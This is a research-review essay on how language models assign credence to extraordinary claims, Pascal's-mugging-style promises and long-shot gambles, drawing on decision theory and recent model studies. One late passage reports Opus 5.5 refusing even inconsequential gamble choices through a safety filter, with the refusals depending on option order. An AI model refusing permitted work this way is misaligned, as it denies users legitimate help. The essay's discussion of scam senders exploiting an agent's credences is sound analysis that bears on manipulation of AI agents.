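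The role assigned to a model also affected these ratings. When the prompt gave a model a list of conspiracy beliefs to hold, average scores on the conspiracy statements rose above 4.5. When the prompt described an ordinary person's age, sex, race, wealth and politics, scores moved towards 3, so models agreed more with statements they had rejected, such as those about UFOs.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether models see connections that the evidence doesn't support, a habit that feeds conspiracy beliefs. They used two stories, one in which a surge of emails comes before a promotion decision and another in which business owners' visits come before a rise in prices. Nine models and 100 people rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "uncertain". People averaged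 4.34 and the models 5.37, with GPT-5.2 averaging 6.24. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but left them about 11 percent above people's.

Mai and colleagues treat any average rating above 4 as an illusion, which seems too strict, because a burst of emails just before a decision is some reason for suspicion. Their control tests on four of the models are more informative. Ratings fell to about 2.6 when the timing was evidence against a link, and were between 6.6 and 7.0 when there was direct evidence of one. The models clearly responded to evidence, but three of the four rated the ambiguous version much closer to the proven one than to the refuted one.

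A separate task had the same problem with its baseline. Participants read 26 statements about one animal community, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about another, 9 of them favourable, then chose a teammate from one of the two. The share of favourable statements was the same for both, but models chose the smaller community only 15 percent of the time, against 46 percent for people. This preference isn't a mistake, because a chooser who starts with a mild prior towards 50 percent, as in the Bayesian sampler with b = 1, would estimate the favourable share at 19/28, or 67.9 percent, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7 percent, for the smaller. Models did make a mistake in a control test where 16 of the 24 statements about the larger community were favourable. The smaller community was then the better choice with or without the prior, but the four models tested chose it only 22 to 35 percent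 of the time.

All of this concerns workplace gossip and price-fixing, which do happen. A model that is too quick to suspect a coworker may still reject the claim that a man has powers from outside the universe.

### Evidence, caution or vocabulary?

The evidence supports a low rating for Harrow's spirits, since investigators have never confirmed that a spirit sent a fever. But models may give that rating for other reasons: they might have learned to sound careful, or they might be responding to the kind of language in which the claim appears.

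*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training lowered stated belief in God and the supernatural in three small models from 2024. In Corso and colleagues' survey, the version of Gemma without safeguards also agreed more with conspiracy statements than the version with safeguards. They speculate that developers train models to reject specific theories, such as those about UFOs, and pay less attention to the general outlook behind them.

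With religion, training may push in the other direction. Guan suggests that developers tune assistants to respect religious belief and avoid judging matters of faith, which could keep ratings of God nearer the middle of the scale than ratings of ghosts. Advice may reflect the same tuning. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared how far 20 models supported users who were thinking of joining or leaving a faith. It reports that models were 17 percent less likely to support becoming an atheist than becoming a Catholic, and about twice as likely to support leaving atheism as leaving Catholicism. A model can apparently rate religious claims below 50 and still be less supportive of atheism in its advice, so neither its ratings nor its advice can be inferred from the other.

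The best evidence for the influence of vocabulary is a result of Guan's that seems to contradict the low ratings. In an earlier study, 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of impressive-sounding nonsense, such as a call to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". They found it more credible when it came from a scientist (4.34 on a seven-point scale) than from a spiritual leader (3.69). Guan tested each of the six models twice, once giving its own view and once answering as a participant. The models found the spiritual leader more credible in ten of the twelve cases, and there was practically no difference in the other two.

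Guan then wrote equally meaningless statements that kept the sentence structure but used words from physics, such as "entropy" and "decoherence". The spiritual leader's ratings fell in all twelve cases, by between 0.4 and 4.6 points, and the scientist now scored higher in ten of them. Neither set of statements means anything, so evidence can't explain the reversal. The models seem to have matched speakers to vocabulary. But Guan used only two statements of each kind, and "credible" could mean "in character" as easily as "true", so the result doesn't show that vocabulary alone sets a model's probabilities.

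Two other studies make it more plausible that vocabulary influences these ratings. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the probabilities models give to text don't reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones, so a model needs something more to tell a supernatural cause from an unusual natural one. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models rarely bring religion into their answers to everyday ethical questions, though they do so more often when the subject is grief. A question about sick goats or cracked walls may simply lead a model to use the secular language in which people usually discuss such things, and so to give spirits a low rating.

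Guan's data can't distinguish between what a model learned from text and what later training added. Guan points out that comparing an open model before and after instruction tuning would help. Rewording one spiritual claim in several styles, without changing its content, would directly test the effect of vocabulary.

Neither comparison would show how low a model's credence goes if models still answer on a scale from 0 to 100, because a 0 could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Even Llama's average of 0.3 for Harrow's spirits could come from a few ratings of 5 among many zeros.

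## Does a model's credence fall as the claimed payoff rises?

An accurate credence in the office email wouldn't show that the agent is safe from its sender, who can always write again and raise the stakes. The agent's credence also has to fall fast enough as the stakes rise.

Suppose the sender asks for 5 dollars and promises to send back N dollars. Let p(N) be the agent's credence that he will do so when N is the amount he names. The expected return is

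N × p(N)

An agent that chooses by expected value alone pays the 5 dollars whenever its expected return is more than 5 dollars. If its credence never falls below a floor f, the expected return on a promise of N dollars is at least f × N, so any promise above 5/f dollars is enough to make it pay. That threshold is 500 dollars for a floor of 1 percent and 5 million dollars for a floor of one in a million. The tests on ordinary events don't rule out a floor of 0.1 percent, which would put the threshold at 5,000 dollars.

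Having no floor doesn't make the agent safe. If p(N) = 1/√N, its credence sinks towards zero as the promise grows, but the expected return is √N, and any promise above 25 dollars gets the money. The expected return stays bounded only if there is a constant C such that

p(N) ≤ C/N for every N

So in the long run, each tenfold increase in the promise has to cut the credence at least tenfold. The agent might still lose money. If p(N) is exactly 10/N for promises above 10 dollars, the agent pays the 5 dollars every time, but the sender can't get more than 10 dollars out of it, however much he promises.

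When a stranger promises money, ordinary knowledge is mostly enough to make credence fall as the amount rises. Few strangers can hand over a million dollars, and nobody can hand over 10³⁰, which is far more than all the money in the world. Claims of magical powers are harder to discount by size, because a being that runs our universe as a simulation might find it as easy to spare a quadrillion people as a trillion. A sensible credence could therefore fall steeply for payoffs that require ordinary wealth, then level off at the small chance that the sender is such a being. Once it levels off, the sender can raise the expected payoff just by promising more, as he could if the credence had a fixed floor.

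### Short descriptions of enormous numbers

The universal prior levels off in much the same way. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) credits Ray Solomonoff with the theory behind it, which combines Occam's razor with the principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable.

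That penalty does little against enormous numbers with short descriptions, such as the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3. In binary, the exponents of 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ are 1111 and 11110, so 10³⁰ takes about one more bit to describe. Its weight is therefore roughly half as large, while the payoff is a quadrillion times larger. In general, describing 10ᵏ takes about log₂ k bits, plus a few to mark where the exponent ends. The weight therefore falls roughly as 1/k, but it would have to fall at least as fast as 1/10ᵏ to keep the expected return bounded.

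In his 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky explains that moderately large numbers needn't cause trouble. A full description of the mugger's universe, powers and motives might take more than 332 bits, and a weight of 2⁻³³², about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, would offset a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. But this fails for a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), because the description would have to be about a googol bits long. Yudkowsky would put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸, so the quintillion happy days in Bostrom's dialogue don't worry him much.

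de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the difficulty doesn't depend on a mugger. He considered an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with what it has seen, and assumed that some positive computable function sets a lower limit on those probabilities. He then constructed a sequence of hypotheses whose payoffs grow with the largest output that any of the first n computer programs can produce. That quantity exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, so it repeatedly exceeds one divided by the lower limit on the probability. Infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum therefore have a size of at least 1, and the sum doesn't converge. If a computer can calculate the agent's utilities, the sum converges only when those utilities are bounded.

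de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that interact repeatedly with their surroundings. An agent of this kind couldn't choose between two brands of printer paper by expected utility, since each purchase would have some minute chance of vast consequences. He suggested bounding the utilities as the simplest solution, and also mentioned considering fewer hypotheses or caring about something other than one's own perceptions.

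### The leverage penalty

The best-known repair, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, lowers the credence instead. *Pascal's Muggle* develops it under the name "leverage penalty". If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before you look at any evidence, your probability of being that person should therefore be about 1/N. The penalty grows in proportion to N, even when N can be named in a few words.

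The main objection is that the penalty can make an agent ignore strong evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, and when his victim refuses, he opens a gap in the sky. The victim still refuses. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could favor one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10^(10²⁶), far less than a googolplex. Later a colleague shows the victim simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The victim rejects those too, because if they were true, people alive today could affect whether a googolplex descendants ever exist.

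The objection is much weaker at smaller scales. Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that the hundred billion people who have ever lived could determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The leverage penalty assigns a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸ to being one of those people. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which he says you get by looking around a room.

A low credence doesn't always lead to a refusal, either. Suppose the fire in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The victim's credence rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, and multiplying by N lives gives a billion expected lives. The victim should pay even though he is still practically certain that the mugger is lying, and the offer would have the same expected value if the mugger had promised to save far more people. Yudkowsky finds this a bit suspicious. He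 would prefer an agent that saw the fire and asked whether its original 1/N was a mistake. He admits that such an agent's probabilities would be incoherent and that he hasn't fully specified the rule it would follow.

With a penalty of exactly 1/N, an agent that sums over every possible N also gets an infinite total, because each N adds N × 1/N = 1. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, though he calls the problem "wide-open". De Blanc's theorem can fail to apply to this combination, because the probabilities can shrink too fast for any computable lower limit to hold.

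The penalty also misses Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, because it counts people. Yudkowsky mentions a version of the penalty that counts points in a network of causes instead, which might cover this case. The EA Forum discussion *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends near-certainty that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that some long shots can still be worth taking even when credence falls as the payoff rises.

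### What would training produce?

Even if training tends to find simple patterns that fit the data, a language model needn't favor claims that are simple to state. It could instead follow a simple rule such as "the bigger the promise, the less likely it is." A model that did favor simply stated claims, as the universal prior does, would treat promises of 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ dollars almost alike. Its resemblance to the universal prior could still only be partial because, as Hutter notes, no program can calculate that prior to a guaranteed accuracy.

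Predicting text also doesn't push a model to lower its credences in proportion to the payoff. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that predictions based on a simplicity prior converge, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. Convergence can fail only when an agent multiplies those probabilities by payoffs, which predicting text doesn't require.

A model could instead learn its credences from how people react to boasts, scams and fantasy novels. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models' internal representations reflect people's judgments of how plausible events are. A model that learned these judgments would probably trust a stranger's promise of a million dollars less than his promise of twenty dollars.

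It's much less clear that the pattern would continue to 10³⁰. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* argued that once a number is too large to check or imagine, its size becomes irrelevant, and one should either submit to the threat or treat it as a bluff. Yudkowsky has also complained about people online shrinking numbers written in arrow notation to "a billion". Text like this gives a model little reason to distinguish a googol from a googolplex. So learning from human reactions and preferring simple hypotheses might well both produce a credence that hardly changes once the numbers are enormous.

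The closest measurement is of exaggerated prices. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro short stories in which someone says what a kettle, watch or laptop cost. For each stated price, from 50 dollars into the thousands, the models rated how probable each of several actual prices was. The probability of exaggeration was the sum of the probabilities of actual prices below the stated one.

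Only Claude consistently rated exaggeration as more likely when the stated price was higher. The other two models rated exaggeration as less likely than people did. All three models estimated ordinary prices much as people did, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but they mostly interpreted the speaker's statements literally. Adding a worked example of reasoning about the speaker's purpose to the prompt raised the correlation between Gemini's interpretations and people's from 0.37 to 0.60.

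Newer models may be just as literal. *CogGym* (2026) repeated the task with a laptop that a buyer said cost 51 dollars. People gave the literal price a probability of about 19 percent on average, while GPT-5.2 gave it about 80 percent and a Gemini model gave it 100 percent every time. This test used a single low price, so it can't show how credence changes with the size of the claim. The earlier study's prices spanned only about two powers of ten, and its scenario of a friend exaggerating the price of a kettle doesn't involve anyone trying to get money.

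In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised much larger tips, offering five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, either a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer to difficult exam questions. Neither offer had a meaningful effect on overall accuracy. This doesn't show whether the models believed the promises, because a model would produce the same result if it disbelieved both or if it believed both but had no use for money.

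### Measuring the slope

No published study appears to have measured how a language model's credence in a promise changes with the size of the promise, though the test would be simple. A researcher would keep the sender, his story and the 5-dollar demand fixed, and raise N from 10 to 10³⁰ in powers of ten. For each N, in a separate conversation, the model would state its credence as "1 in 10ᵏ". The researcher would then fit a line

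log p(N) = a + b × log N

where b is the slope. The table shows four possible slopes for a model that starts with a credence of 1 percent in a promise of 10 dollars.

| Slope b | Credence at N = 10¹⁰ | Expected return at N = 10¹⁰ | Expected return at N = 10³⁰ | Promise above which paying $5 is favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $10²⁸ | $500 |
| −0.5 | 1 in 3.2 million | $3,200 | $32 trillion | $25,000 |
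| −1 | 1 in 100 billion | $0.10 | $0.10 | None |
| −2 | 1 in 10²⁰ | $10⁻¹⁰ | $10⁻³⁰ | None |

At a slope of 0, the model's credence stays the same however large the promise is. Between 0 and −1, credence falls as the promise grows, but too slowly, so a sender who keeps raising N will eventually succeed. This pattern is the easiest to misread, because a credence of one in 3.2 million looks like healthy scepticism. At −1, the expected return is the same for any size of promise, so only better evidence could change the model's choice. If the slope is steeper than −1, larger promises are less attractive than small ones.

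A single fitted line can hide how the credence behaves at large values of N. Suppose the credence falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in N until it reaches one in a million, at N = 100,000, and then stays there. The slope is −1 over the range that covers most scams and 0 above it. The researcher should therefore report N × p(N) at every step as well as the fitted slope. If a model answers exactly 0, no slope can be calculated because zero has no logarithm, so the researcher would have to count such answers separately.

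The numbers themselves could also distort the answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that models score the same text differently when the rating scale changes, so the test needs at least two logarithmic scales. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Changing only the numerical scale of the payoffs changed how much they cooperated, often in opposite directions. One check is to restate the promise in cents, which multiplies the number by 100 without changing the amount promised. Another is to keep the promise at 10 dollars and put the huge number elsewhere in the story, such as the number of stars in the sender's universe. If credence falls as much as it does when the promise is huge, the model is reacting to the large number rather than the payoff.

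Notation matters for similar reasons. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) tested whether models compare numbers as quantities or as strings of digits. It used numbers from 0 to 999, each a single token for the models studied. Written out, 10³⁰ has 31 digits, so a model has to combine several tokens to work out its size. A test should therefore include the same promise written in digits, in words and as a power of ten.

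A slope of −1 is the right threshold only if the agent values the payoff in proportion to its size. If value grows as N to the power ρ, a slope of −ρ is enough. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had nine models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between 0.20 and 12 pounds, and found exponents of 0.01 to 0.37. If those exponents governed choices at every scale, a slope of −0.37 would be enough. But they come from ratings of feelings about small sums, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would value a trillion lives. The slope also matters only if choices follow stated credences. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or declined contracts roughly in line with their own stated chances of success, though they might not treat a mugger's offer the same way.

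Beyond 10³⁰, the researcher would have to use numbers that can in practice be written only as names or formulas, such as a googolplex or 3↑↑↑3. A model can still express a slope of −1 by answering "1 in a googolplex", but it could also produce that answer by copying the number from the question. To check, the researcher could write a prompt in which the sender promises to save a googolplex lives, then ask for the probability that he saves at least one. Saving a googolplex lives includes saving one, so this probability can't be lower than the probability that he saves them all. It has no reason to be anywhere near as small as one in a googolplex, so a model that gave that answer again would probably be copying from the prompt.

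## Do models overweight or neglect small stated probabilities in gambles?

The odds of a lottery are known, unlike those of a stranger's promise, so an agent only has to decide whether to play. Suppose the office agent can buy lottery tickets for a dollar each, and every ticket has its own one-in-a-billion chance of winning 10 billion dollars. A ticket's expected value is 10 dollars, so an agent that chose by expected value alone would spend its whole 200-dollar budget on tickets and lose it all about 4,999,999 times out of 5 million.

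An agent could depart from that calculation in either direction. If it treated one in a billion as zero, it wouldn't pay anything for a ticket, whatever the prize. If it treated one in a billion as one in a million, it would value a ticket at 10,000 dollars.

### How people weight small probabilities

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, a person acts as though each stated probability p were a different number, the decision weight w(p). Their 1992 version calculates it as

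w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here g controls how far the weights depart from the stated probabilities, and at g = 1 they are equal. *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) cites estimates of g for people of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and of about 0.7 from a later study. At g = 0.61, people overweight probabilities below about 34 percent and underweight those above it.

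| Stated probability | Weight at g = 0.61 | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0145 | 14.5 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00022 | 219 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000032 | 3,200 |

When p is tiny, the denominator is close to 1, so w(p) is roughly p^g and exaggerates p by a larger factor as p shrinks.

Prospect theory also replaces each amount of money with a subjective value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* cites the standard estimate of about x^0.88 for a gain of x dollars. Combined with the probability weighting curve, this makes a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars worth as much as 577 dollars in cash. Hardly anyone would pay that for a gamble with an expected value of one dollar, so the formula probably already fails at probabilities well above one in a billion. Kahneman and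 Tversky remarked in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight.

Ignoring small probabilities is called small-probability neglect, and an agent that does this needs a rule for which probabilities to ignore. Suppose a raffle has ten million tickets, each winning a slightly different prize. Each outcome has a probability of one in ten million, so an agent that ignored every outcome rarer than one in a million would value a ticket at nothing, even though the ticket is certain to win. The rule makes more sense if the agent applies it to the chance of winning *at least* a given amount.

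### Do these curves fit language models?

The evidence for human-like probability weighting in language models is mixed. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) cite one earlier study that found signs of it, and another in which models looked more rational than people, or less consistent. They also had six small open models choose between pairs of randomly generated gambles, and looked for the utility function that best predicted each model's choices. A utility function is a formula for how much each amount of money is worth.

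The best function predicted 94 percent of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60 percent for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the fitted curve is very weak evidence about the reasoning model. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier work for often interpreting fitted curves without checking how well they fit. Their basic formula also multiplies each utility by the *stated* probability, so it measures how a model values money and assumes that the model uses the odds as given. If a model distorted the odds, the formula might fit its choices badly.

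Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-9B's choices fit expected utility theory or prospect theory. Each gamble gave some chance of winning $0, $50 and $100. Gemma chose between two gambles, and a new random gamble then replaced the one it rejected. After 3,000 choices, the researchers mapped Gemma's preferences from the gambles it had kept. Lines joining equally attractive gambles on this map would be straight and parallel under expected utility theory and would fan out under prospect theory. Gemma's map matched neither pattern.

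This is evidence against simply applying human theories to Gemma, though the comparison was visual and used only one version of prospect theory, with g = 0.52. Another value of g might have fit better. The map also provides little evidence about rare prizes, because the researchers drew the new gambles evenly from all possible ones, and only about six in 3,000 would have had less than a one-in-1,000 chance of paying 100 dollars.

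The 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues suggests that a model might pick up something like human weighting from how often different numbers appear in its training data, even without data on human choices. They trained a tiny model, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million expected-value calculations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version of the training data, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as are the probabilities that English phrases usually express. They fitted the weighting curve to that model's internal representations of the numbers from 0 to 1 and got g = 0.58, close to the human 0.61. Versions trained on evenly spread numbers showed less human-like distortion, as did the general-purpose model LLaMA-3-70B.

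But 0.58 describes representations, not choices, and the training data gave probabilities to only two decimal places, so it included none between 0 and 1 percent. Overweighting also needn't make long shots attractive. The same representations gave a value curve of x^0.42 for gains. If both curves applied to choices even at very small probabilities, a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars would be worth less than a tenth of a cent, because the value curve would shrink the prize by more than the overweighting raised its probability.

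### The same odds in different stories

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested a different part of prospect theory, the claim that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Payne gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 stories that each offered three options of equal expected value. In one, a coach chooses tactics with two minutes left in a championship game. A cautious plan gains half a point for certain, a balanced one has a 50 percent chance of gaining one point, and an all-out attack has a 25 percent chance of gaining two.

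When the game was tied, the models chose the cautious plan 88.8 percent of the time and the all-out attack less than 1 percent. When the team was 15 points behind and the same numbers were described as points the opponent would be kept from scoring, they chose the all-out attack 85.6 percent of the time. A story about changing careers had the opposite effect. The models took the safe option 87.2 percent of the time when the story was about avoiding losses, but only 41.6 percent when it was about gains. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in purely mathematical form, the pattern that prospect theory predicts disappeared.

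Sports teams are commonly advised to take desperate measures when 15 points down, so the models may have been following that advice instead of showing a general attitude to losses. They still made opposite choices at identical odds in different stories. A model's behaviour in a plain lottery is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the same odds in an email about magical powers. The experiment also hardly tests how models weight small probabilities, because the lowest probability in the coaching story was 25 percent, which the human curve converts to 29 percent.

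The choice can also depend on whom the model is choosing for. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of survey respondents, and asked the models to predict which lotteries they had picked. The lowest nonzero chance of the better prize was 10 percent. Both models predicted more caution than the people had shown, and their predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English. An agent that tries to choose as its user would might therefore be too careful.

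### Newer models and expected value

The most detailed study of newer models is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that models treat as equal to a gamble. In the basic test, a model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (abstract points) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers repeated each of the eleven choices 50 times and fitted a curve to find the sure amount at which the model would pick either option equally often.

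The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens. A model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens, but prefers 10 tokens to the gamble, has a switching point of 9.5.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It rose less steadily among the smaller models, with GPT-5.4 nano as low as 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 came within half a token of neutrality. GPT-4.1's figure is close to the 7.5 implied by the human curves for weighting and value. But a value curve of x^0.71 with no weighting would fit it just as well, so we can't conclude that GPT-4.1 distorted the odds.

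In a separate test, nine current models chose for themselves, for a human and for another AI. The table shows their certainty equivalents for the same gamble.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
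| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Five of the models were clearly more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The office agent spends a person's money, so the middle column applies to it. When the researchers added that each token was worth 10 dollars to the person, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, while GPT-5.6's did not change.

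Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are closer to neutral because they increasingly work out the expected value and act on it. Older OpenAI models were more neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. Older models could usually do the arithmetic, though. The researchers had two other language models classify 13,538 answers that went against expected value. Most of the models tested had stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of their answers in this set, and they rarely got it wrong. The surrounding story seems to matter less to newer models' choices. Among answers that followed expected value, the share in which the model ignored the story entirely rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written explanation may not be the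 real cause of its choice.

The October 2026 study of affect found similar behaviour in other models, using gambles of up to 12 pounds. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 chose a 50/50 gamble over a sure amount 94.3 to 99.9 percent of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and 0.2 to 10 percent of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, at 83.5 and 10.8 percent. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. Prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of the nine models, but this isn't evidence of a human-like weighting curve, because every gamble was 50/50 and the choices can show at most one point on the curve.

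In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble only 31.9 percent of the time when it was the better option and 22.8 percent of the time when it was the worse one. In a test with dollars by Mikaelson and colleagues, the same model stayed within 4 percent of neutrality. Their prompt stated the gamble's expected value and asked for reasoning before the answer, which may explain the difference.

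### Where caution remains

The dollar test also showed caution in models that looked neutral with tokens. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability, and the expected values ranged from 10 dollars to 10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at 10 dollars but accepted about 8 percent less than the expected value at 10 million. Over the same range, the gap grew from about 5 percent to 15 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10 to 24 percent for Sonnet 5. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied people, who also become more cautious as stakes rise, or that safety training may have made the models careful with important decisions.

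In one of 13 realistic scenarios, a manager of a teachers' pension fund chose between a sure return and an even chance of earning 12 percent or 2 percent. This was the only scenario in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk averse.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing an investment portfolio with a single token of output and no written reasoning. One choice was between a portfolio with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. A risk-neutral chooser would take the higher expected return, which requires no calculation, so a lack of room to calculate doesn't explain the models' caution.

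Standard deviation is a poor way to describe gambles with long odds, though. A one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars has an expected value of one dollar and a standard deviation of about 31,600 dollars. A chooser that penalized standard deviation even slightly would refuse this gamble even if it were free and so carried no risk of loss. We therefore can't infer from the portfolio results how the twelve models would treat such a gamble.

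Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the 13 realistic scenarios. In the pension scenario, it calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return but said that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. Another scenario involved how many of every 100 decisions the model could make without human review. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over an even chance of 80 or 10, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini and GPT-5.6 were offered a guarantee of 34 instead of 14. They compared it with the gamble's expected value of 45 and chose the gamble.

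Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four leading models that the researchers tested with reworded questions. The standard deviation of its answers was 0.312 tokens, and none of the others exceeded 0.034. The study's text describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable", but a higher standard deviation means less stability. Its certainty equivalent also changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the sure amounts together or one at a time, while the other models' certainty equivalents didn't change.

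Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused every time when choosing tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no consequences, and 69 percent of the time when choosing for a human. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so they are weak evidence of how the model values a gamble. In the scenario about decisions without review, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did. The evidence points away from the researchers' description of the refusals as more extreme risk aversion, because a dislike of risk wouldn't depend so heavily on the order of the options.

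### From even odds to one in a billion

All the gambles in the Rethink Priorities study had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues say that choices with a very low probability of an extreme payoff still need study, so any prediction about the office agent's lottery is an extrapolation.

A neutral model might be expected to buy the tickets because it seems to choose by multiplying each payoff by its probability and picking the larger result. If GPT-5.6 does this, it can do so at any odds. Multiplying 10⁻⁹ by 10 billion dollars is no harder than halving 20 tokens, and it gives 10 dollars, more than the price of a ticket. GPT-5.6 also gave nearly the same answers however the researchers worded the question, as one would expect from a model applying a fixed rule.

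But several rules give the same answers at even odds. Under each of the four rules in the table below, a model would choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens. It would also choose a sure 10 tokens over the gamble, if it takes the sure amount when the two are equal. All four rules would therefore give a score of about 9.5 on the basic test.

| Rule | Exact value of a 50% chance of 20 tokens | Value of a one-in-a-billion chance of $1 billion |
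|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | $1 |
| Stated odds, with money valued at x^0.87 | 9.02 | 4.5 cents |
| Weighted odds with g = 0.69, with money valued in proportion | 9.08 | $617 |
| Expected value, but any chance below one in a million counts as zero | 10 | $0 |

Smaller steps between the sure amounts would distinguish the two middle rules from expected value. No test at even odds could detect the last rule, because a model could pass every such test and still never buy a one-in-a-billion ticket.

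Models might also switch rules at long odds. Some models that usually followed expected value stopped doing so when a scenario stated that a low result would trigger a disaster, such as a bridge closing. They then consistently avoided the gamble, however the researchers worded it. A model trained on many warnings about lotteries could have a similar rule for very unlikely prizes. The rise in caution between 10 dollars and 10 million also suggests that models might reject such gambles, because a one-in-a-billion gamble needs an enormous prize to be worth much. But that effect was mild. If a model marked down a ticket with an expected value of 10 dollars by 8 percent, or even 80 percent, it would still value the ticket at more than a dollar.

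Given the argument from calculation, GPT-5.6 would probably buy a ticket in a bare numerical test that gave it room to reason. The argument is much weaker for a model that has to answer at once. In kosti's bets on prime numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't reason first and kept choosing the likelier outcome long after its payoff had become trivial. The argument is also weaker for Opus 5, which often calculated the expected value and then decided against it. Any test at long odds would also have to offer clearly better than fair terms, because most models in the affect study took the sure amount when the expected values were equal. A model that chose a sure dollar over a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars might only be breaking a tie between equal expected values.

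## What will models pay for a gamble of infinite expected value?

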